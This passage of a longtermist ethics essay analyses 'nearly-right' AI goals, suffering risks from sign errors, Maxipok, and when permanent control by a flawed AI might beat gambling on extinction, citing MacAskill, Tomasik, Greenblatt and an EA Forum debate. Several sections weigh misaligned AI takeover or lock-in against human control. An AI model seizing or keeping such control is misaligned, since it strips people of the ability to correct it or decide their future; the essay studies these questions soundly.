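If w is 10 and the suffering is a hundredth as intense as it could be, the value of an otherwise perfect future stays above zero until bad things take up 91% of its resources. If the good resources are used only a tenth as well as possible, that threshold falls to 50%. So a small amount of intense suffering could be as bad as a vast amount of mild suffering. If an AI is careless about both happiness and suffering, the outcome depends on which of the two its mistakes produce more of.

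These shares apply to a linear view. If goodness has a low upper limit and we sum goods and bads separately, far smaller shares are enough to make the future worse than extinction.

### Whether better alignment could make things worse

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no money at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between. The risk is likewise highest somewhere between no alignment research and perfect research. With no research, an AI's goal might have nothing to do with human values, so a near miss would be very unlikely, and with perfect research there would be no miss.

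Suppose alignment has two steps, making the AI care about minds and then getting the details right. Each step works with probability p, independently of the other. If both work, the future is worth 1. If the first fails, it is worth 0. If only the first works, the future is worth −L. The expected value is:

p² − p(1 − p)L

The expected value is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). Each step must work more than half the time if a near miss is as bad as success is good (L = 1), and more than 91% of the time if a near miss is ten times as bad. When L = 1, raising p from 0 to 25% lowers the expected value from 0 to about −0.13, and raising p further increases it again.

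But developers may already be past the dangerous part of the curve. They train AI systems on human writing and human judgements, so the systems' goals will probably involve people by default. If the first step is certain to work, the expected value is p − (1 − p)L, which always rises with p. The risk of a near miss is then a reason to do more alignment research. This conclusion would be less secure if better alignment also made AI systems more likely to create large numbers of minds before they had the right idea of a good life.

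Even an AI designed to prevent suffering could increase it. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that it could. The AI can remove at most that millionth, but if its goal is reversed, it creates as much suffering as possible. On this simple calculation, giving an AI this goal does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal is greater than about one in a million. Tomasik doesn't treat this as settled. He suspects that concern for suffering is valuable among people who can study such questions, but he is less sure that developers should write it explicitly into an AI's goal.

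No simple goal is safest against every error:

| The AI's intended goal | If its sign is reversed | If its idea of a happy mind is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More happiness and less suffering | As much suffering as possible | Vast numbers of unhappy minds |
| Less suffering only | As much suffering as possible | Few new minds |
| More happiness only | No happiness, but no wish to cause suffering | Vast numbers of unhappy minds |

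Tomasik concludes that people worried about near misses would probably do better to study how to avoid them than to try to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole.

### How likely such futures are

The beings most at risk of having lives worth less than nothing are the least likely to be able to end them. Farmed animals can't, and neither could digital workers whose owner could restart them, or people kept alive by an AI that valued only survival. Designers could also make minds that wanted to go on living however much they suffered. If every being could choose to end its life, this would prevent a great deal of suffering, and perhaps few would ever have lives worth less than nothing. But an AI would have to care about the right to make that choice, and extend it to every kind of mind that can suffer.

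Nobody knows how likely a near miss is. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* asks whether worrying about the worst cases is a kind of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous harm dominates our decisions. Its author had thought such cases would need an extraordinary accident, but became less sure after reading about OpenAI's bug. The bug is good evidence that programmers make sign errors, but much weaker evidence that such an error would survive all the testing of a system powerful enough to control the future.

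Milder near misses may matter more than the worst case. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future like the one with unhappy digital workers, which is worth about −0.05 on the usual scale. This lowers the expected value of the future by 0.005. If a reversed sign would lead to a future worth −10, a one in 2,000 chance of it would lower the expected value by the same amount.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is comparable to the risk of extinction in both severity and probability. An article from 80,000 Hours adds that the long record of past atrocities should lead us to expect more by default. But *Highlights from our digital minds forecasting survey* reports that 67 experts disagreed on whether the welfare of digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) would be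 positive or negative overall.

MacAskill expects missed opportunities to do good to be more common than the creation of bad things. Partly for this reason, he suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain.

People who give suffering much more weight will disagree. If w is a million, the break-even share is about one part in a million, or 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Almost any large civilisation might exceed that, including one run by humans with excellent intentions. On this view, the future may be bad even without the AI's small mistake. An AI that cared only about paperclips might do less harm than the nearly-right AI or humans, provided it could make paperclips without creating anything that suffers.

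## Ranking a flawed permanent future against extinction

A nearly-right future that contains more good than bad is better than extinction, but people will probably never have to choose directly between the two. They are more likely to have to decide how much extinction risk to accept for a chance of avoiding a permanent mistake. Bostrom's rule of thumb for such decisions, which he called Maxipok, is that anyone acting for the good of everybody should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

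People who follow Maxipok treat all OK outcomes alike. Suppose an AI with a slightly wrong goal would permanently lose a third of the possible value. If that counts as OK, avoiding it isn't worth even a tiny extra risk of extinction. If it counts as a catastrophe, it is no better than extinction, and we should accept almost any extinction risk to avoid it, as long as that risk is smaller than the risk of ending up with the AI. So Maxipok leads to opposite choices depending on which outcomes count as OK.

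This wouldn't matter much if hardly any futures fell near the line. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes this precise and calls it Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the values of likely futures form two clusters, one around zero and one much higher, with little in between, and nothing we do can move the outcome outside them. Maxipok follows if the differences within each cluster are also small compared with the gap between them, and if we can change the chance of ending up in the lower one. Almost all the good we could do would then come from preventing catastrophes.

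### Two ways to improve the future

To see what Maxipok leaves out, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we avoid one. A catastrophe counts as 0. The letter x marks the values if we take the action, and b marks the values if we waste our time or money instead:

change in expected value = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

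The first part is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures that avoid one. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only the first.

They give an example in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all times. If the future without this government has a value of 1, the change is:

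(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Governments that followed Maxipok would set up the world government, which would make the future worse in expectation. The world government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. The same calculation applies if governments give permanent control to an AI that prevents all such attacks but has a goal that loses 5% of the future's value.

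The formula counts every catastrophe as exactly 0, which is a gap that matters for nearly-right AI. Let C be the average value of the future after a catastrophe. The expected value is then P × K + (1 − P) × C. Suppose P is 0.8, K is 0.1, and some research would raise C from 0.01 to 0.05 by making an AI that seized power a little more likely to create happy minds. That research adds 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 to the expected value. Preventing every catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018, only about twice as much. The research has no value under the original formula because it changes neither P nor K.

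### Do futures come in two kinds?

MacAskill and Assadi aren't convinced that reflection, a low ceiling on value, or the superiority of the best uses of resources would make futures fall into two clusters, as Dichotomy claims. They also give two general arguments against Dichotomy.

First, different groups may divide up the future's resources. Even if only one use of resources is worth anything, the future could have any value between 0 and 1, depending on the share controlled by groups that choose that use. People could also influence these shares in advance, and giving better values a slightly larger share would improve the future even if it prevented no catastrophe.

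This argument is weaker if there are very many groups. Suppose each group independently has a 10% chance of using its equal share perfectly and otherwise wastes it. With ten groups, the value of the future varies widely around 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.095. With 10,000 groups, the standard deviation is only 0.003, so nearly all surviving futures are worth about 0.1. Futures would again form two clusters, one near 0.1 and one at extinction. But this wouldn't restore Maxipok, because raising each group's chance from 10% to 11% would still make the surviving futures 10% more valuable.

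Division of resources also does little to refute Dichotomy when a single AI controls everything. In that case, the future's value depends on what is wrong with the AI's goal. In the simple examples with two goods, swapping their weights kept between 50% and 99.5% of the possible value, while leaving out an essential good kept none. These results look more like a range than two clusters. But if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than similar uses, almost every error leaves the future with close to zero value.

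MacAskill and Assadi's other argument is based on uncertainty. Suppose we give equal credence to two theories, one on which the future is worth either 0 or 1, and another on which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of a future worth between 0.1 and 0.9 is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. To believe in Dichotomy, we would have to be nearly sure of the first theory.

MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick. If the best futures are far better on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories largely determine the average even if we think they are unlikely. For example, someone might argue that little is at stake unless there are moral facts, and that if there are, civilisations will converge on them. They reply that people could ignore the moral facts or avoid learning them. They also find that a ceiling on value doesn't make the best futures any better under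 any of the usual ways of comparing moral theories.

#### A weaker version

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who says he was once broadly persuaded by Maxipok, thinks its critics chose too strong a claim to argue against. In a comment collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he suggests the weaker claim that most things that could become permanent and move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could have had without them. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and people who follow Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

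Cotton-Barratt offers this as an intuition and allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that would use it well and one that wouldn't. The world government that loses 5% would be another exception. The arguments about fragile values are meant to settle whether a nearly-right AI would also be an exception, so we can't use his version to settle it.

He also objects that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, so we should ask how often Maxipok gives good advice compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi show that some good actions don't prevent catastrophes, but he says they don't show that looking for such actions works better on average than following Maxipok. This seems right, and Maxipok has a practical advantage too. Rival governments might find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should last forever.

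MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events in which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A 1% chance of permanently losing a tenth of that value would qualify. But a reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* complained that we don't even know how to reduce existential risk, since some people would slow AI development and others would continue it so that careless developers don't get ahead. A broader goal would give people even more to disagree about.

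### Which lock-ins count as catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt's 10% threshold for a catastrophe is a share of the value we would otherwise have had, so it depends on how well we expect humans to do without the AI. Suppose the AI's future is worth 0.08. For an optimist who thinks humans would have achieved 0.9, the threshold is 0.09, so this future is a catastrophe. For a pessimist who thinks they would have achieved 0.1, the threshold is only 0.01, and this future is a mild disappointment. Forethought uses a stricter definition, on which an existential catastrophe makes the future roughly as bad as extinction. By that definition, it isn't clear that 0.08 is a catastrophe, whether the optimist or the pessimist is right.

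The line also affects how important it seems to prevent catastrophes at all. In MacAskill's example of an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 0.1, making every surviving future as good as possible would add 36 times as much value as making survival certain. In general, the ratio is:

P × (1 − K) / ((1 − P) × K)

| Chance of survival (P) | Value if we survive (K) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect futures | Ratio |
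|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |

The two problems are equally large when P and K are equal. No one could completely solve either, but in the first row, raising K from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

MacAskill counts AI takeover as a failure to survive, which makes sense if the AI's future is worthless but not if its goal is nearly right. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a nearly-right lock-in worth 0.08, and an 80% chance of an open future worth 0.1. If we count the lock-in as a failure to survive, P is 80% and the ratio is 36. If we count it as a poor way of surviving, P is 90%, K is about 0.098, and the ratio is about 83, even though the probability and value of each outcome are the same.

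#### A week of debate

Members of the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, faced the same difficulty in March 2025. Toby Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, asked them to spend a week debating whether extra effort should go towards reducing the chance of our extinction or towards improving the futures in which we survive. "Our" meant Earth-originating intelligent life, so a future in which conscious AI systems killed all humans and then lived good lives would count as survival.

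In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion that Tremlett hosted during the week, participants gave very different odds of extinction this century. Moorhouse put them well below 1%, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI systems behind. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk at about 90% unless governments enforce one. He expects AI to wipe out the biosphere, and doubts that the remaining AI systems would matter morally. MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for a disaster this century after which intelligent life never returned. Moorhouse and Colbourn disagree partly because their forecasts differ, and partly about whether a world where only AI systems survive counts as extinction.

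One commenter on the announcement doubted that we need to separate work that makes survival more likely from work that makes surviving futures better. Preventing an AI takeover could be the best way to do both. Similarly, a serious car crash is worth avoiding because it might kill you and because you might survive it badly injured.

In the week's *Discussion Thread*, several people who favoured or leaned towards preventing extinction doubted that anybody could do much to improve the long-term future in other ways. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position. He replied in the symposium that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, and that he had been sceptical of it himself. He added that many people already want to prevent extinction, while hardly anyone is trying to make sure that a misaligned AI would produce a somewhat better future even if it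 killed us all.

### How much risk to run

We can avoid arguing over labels by comparing a particular lock-in with a particular gamble. Suppose people could give permanent control to an AI with a nearly-right goal. The AI would prevent extinction and bring about a future worth v. If they refuse, they have a chance q of surviving with their future still open, and that future is worth K on average. Otherwise they go extinct. Refusing is worth:

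q × K + (1 − q) × 0 = qK

So the lock-in is the better prospect whenever v is greater than qK. The table applies this to an AI whose future is worth 0.08.

| Average value of an open future (K) | Chance of survival at which the two are equal | Largest risk of extinction worth running to stay open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.08 or less | none | none |

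Someone who expects great things from humanity should accept an enormous risk of extinction to keep this AI out of power. A pessimist who expects a human-run future to be worth only 0.1 should accept the AI if keeping it out of power carries a risk of extinction above 20%. The pessimist agrees that the AI would permanently lose 92% of the possible value, but expects humans to lose 90% of it anyway.

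Pessimists have less to fear from a flawed AI if they are pessimistic only about people. But the reasons for expecting little from humans often apply to the AI as well. If great futures are a narrower target than we thought, and this halves both v and K, the AI's future is worth 0.04 and the open one 0.05. The two options are still equal at an 80% chance of survival. Only the ratio of v to K matters for this choice, so we need to know how the AI compares with us, but not how good the best feasible future is.

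The ratio also depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose the AI would give people a common-sense utopia around the Sun and waste everything else. If value has a low ceiling, that future might be worth 0.8 and an open future 0.95, so people should accept the AI unless their chance of survival if they refuse is above 84%. If value grows linearly with resources, the utopia is worth about one part in 10^22 of the best feasible future, and they should refuse the AI at almost any risk of extinction.

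In the symposium, MacAskill gives a milder version of this choice, between a guaranteed utopia of this kind and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. If value increases linearly with size, the gamble is worth twice as much as the guaranteed utopia. MacAskill finds it problematic to choose the gamble, but refusing it implies that the larger utopia is less than ten times as good as the smaller one. He thinks views on which value levels off also have serious problems, and he has no view he is happy with.

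K might be lower than usual in worlds where people face this choice. MacAskill points out that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in the long run. If humans in general would achieve 0.1, but a civilisation that has let its extinction risk rise to 50% would achieve only 0.06, the nearly-right AI is better even if that civilisation would otherwise be certain to survive. But such a civilisation may also have done a poor job of giving the AI its goal.

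### What would follow extinction

The rule so far gives extinction a value of 0, although another species or aliens might later make use of the resources. If extinction is worth z on average, refusing the AI is worth qK + (1 − q)z, so the lock-in is better only if:

(v − z) / (K − z) > q

If we round Forethought's odds to 50% for another species on Earth, and 50% for aliens if there is none, the chance that somebody uses the resources is 75%. Suppose they would do as well as humans on average, with K at 0.1. Then z is 0.075, and the AI's 0.08 beats the gamble only if the chance of survival is below 20%, rather than below 80%.

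So the pessimist who was ready to accept the AI at a 20% risk of extinction should now accept it only if the risk is at least 80%. Giving up the resources to a nearly-right AI loses more value if others would have used them well.

In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that another species would replace us, because he thinks evolution probably doesn't tend to repeat a technological culture like ours, which builds on itself from one generation to the next. If only aliens could replace us, z falls to 0.05 and the options are equal at a 60% chance of survival. The value of z also depends on what causes the extinction. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave other species a chance, but an AI that killed everyone and then spread through space might leave no room for either a later species or aliens. In that case, z is the value of whatever the AI goes on to do.

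Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ranked the possibilities in a comment on Tremlett's announcement, from best to worst:

1. A fairly enlightened human society that shares his moral outlook, with power widely shared
2. Human control that is about as democratic as now
3. A human dictator
4. Human extinction with other primates surviving, which might lead to a new civilisation within 10 to 100 million years
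5. The destruction of all life on Earth, with no AI left behind
6. A takeover by misaligned AI
7. The destruction of all life on Earth in a universe where no aliens would use our resources
8. Various futures of vast suffering

Greenblatt ranks AI takeover below a dead Earth because he thinks aliens would have about a 50% chance of settling most of the region, and would share our preferences much more than the AI would. If there are no aliens, he prefers AI takeover to a dead Earth. This is one person's guess about misaligned AI in general. A nearly-right AI could rank higher because it would share more of our preferences.

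#### Value without us

People who expect nothing of value from an AI that killed humanity may be imagining the wrong kind of AI. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many of them picture a paperclip maximiser, or something with more or less random preferences. It also quotes Christiano as saying that many people feel strongly that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Both reactions seem too general. How much happiness an AI creates depends on whether it fills the galaxies with joyful minds or with machines that feel nothing, regardless of how clever it is or whether any of those minds are human.

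An AI can count as unaligned just because it isn't trying to do what its operators want, and such an AI could still do a lot of good. Somebody might prefer giving it permanent control of the universe to accepting a 10% risk of extinction so that humans can decide the future. If extinction is worth 0, they must think the AI's future is worth more than 90% of what humans would achieve if they survived. By their standards, the AI's goals are then nearly right, regardless of whom it obeys.

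Tremlett's definition, which counts happy AI successors as survivors, bothered some voters in the debate. One of them ignored it because it seemed to change the ordinary meaning of extinction. Tremlett considered counting a takeover as extinction if the AI systems weren't conscious or morally valuable. Another participant objected that people would then have to agree on what is valuable before they could agree on whether we were extinct. The same participant asked how to classify a takeover by an AI system with only a little moral value. On a scale from 0 to 1, we can give that future a small positive number.

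### Better futures and permissible choices

The break-even rule ranks prospects, but it doesn't determine what anyone is allowed to do. If an open future would be worth 0.9, refusing an AI worth 0.08 is the better prospect even if refusal carries a 90% chance of extinction, because its expected value is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. A government that refused on these grounds would risk a 90% chance of killing everyone alive for the sake of people who might exist later. Most of us would think this monstrous, and one can think so while accepting every number in the calculation.

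MacAskill accepts that we have special obligations to people alive today, which generally favour survival. He says he isn't arguing for giving up common sense when abstract arguments recommend something that seems harmful. But duties to living people don't always favour the lock-in. Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned takeover would have about a one in three chance of killing nearly all humans within a century. A nearly-right AI would presumably be less dangerous, but people might have a right not to lose control of their future permanently, even to something that would treat them well.

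Some people go further and deny that creating happy people makes the world better. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who took part in the symposium, thinks we should improve people's lives rather than create more happy people. On this view, most of what makes an open future so valuable doesn't count. Suppose people alive now would do 90% as well under the nearly-right AI as they would in an open future, and everyone who comes later would have a good life either way. The lock-in is then better whenever trying for an open future carries more than a 10% risk of extinction, even if the lock-in wastes almost every galaxy.

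Mogensen argues against St Jules's view by comparing four outcomes, and he thinks he owes the argument to the philosopher Teruji Thomas. The numbers show how well each person's life goes, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

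B and C seem equally good, since each contains three people with lives at 5, 2 and 2. C and D contain the same three people and the same total wellbeing, so D is at least as good as C, assuming we want the largest total for a fixed group. D is therefore at least as good as B, so if B were better than A, D would be better than A too. But D differs from A only in having one extra happy person, and on St Jules's view that can't make it better, so B can't be better than A either.

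So anyone who holds this view has to deny that B is better than A, even though B replaces a life that isn't worth living with two good ones. Mogensen finds that absurd. St Jules admits that the example is compelling, but he takes it as a reason to doubt that outcomes have a single ranking from better to worse. He would rather ask what is better or worse for particular individuals. If he is right, v and K don't measure anything, and we would have to compare the lock-in and the gamble by how good or bad each would be for the people involved.

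### The value of waiting

The break-even rule doesn't account for the fact that after either extinction or lock-in, no one can act on anything they learn. A civilisation that refuses a nearly-right AI can usually accept it later, but once it accepts, it can't reverse that decision.

Suppose people don't know whether an AI's future would be worth 0.6 or 0.02, and think the two equally likely. On average it is worth 0.31. Refusing gives them an 80% chance of an open future worth 0.4, which comes to 0.32. If they have to decide now, they should refuse, but only just. If they can first find out which kind of AI they have, they will accept the good one and refuse the bad one, and their average rises to:

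0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.46

Waiting is then worth an extra 0.14, and it would still be worthwhile if it added its own extinction risk of less than about 30%.

This assumes that people learn something while they wait and then use what they learn. If the AI's only error is a narrow spike that random testing almost never finds, years of the same tests could teach them nothing. Even if they do learn, a dictator who wants to keep power might refuse the good AI and accept one that obeys. Option value is therefore lowest where the people in charge have poor values or don't listen, and those worlds may have the most to gain from a better decision.

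Other lock-ins could happen during the wait. MacAskill thinks some kind of lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's first reaction is that extinction is at least as likely. People would have to guard against both to keep their options open. MacAskill and Assadi suggest international agreements to slow AI development, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them.

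MacAskill hopes for a state he calls "viatopia", in which society can steer itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that is. He thinks it would probably have a very low risk of existential catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions. Such a society could safely turn down a nearly-right AI for a long time. A society with a high annual risk of extinction might not be able to, because a 2% annual risk adds up to about 33% over 20 years, which is more than the wait in the example was worth.
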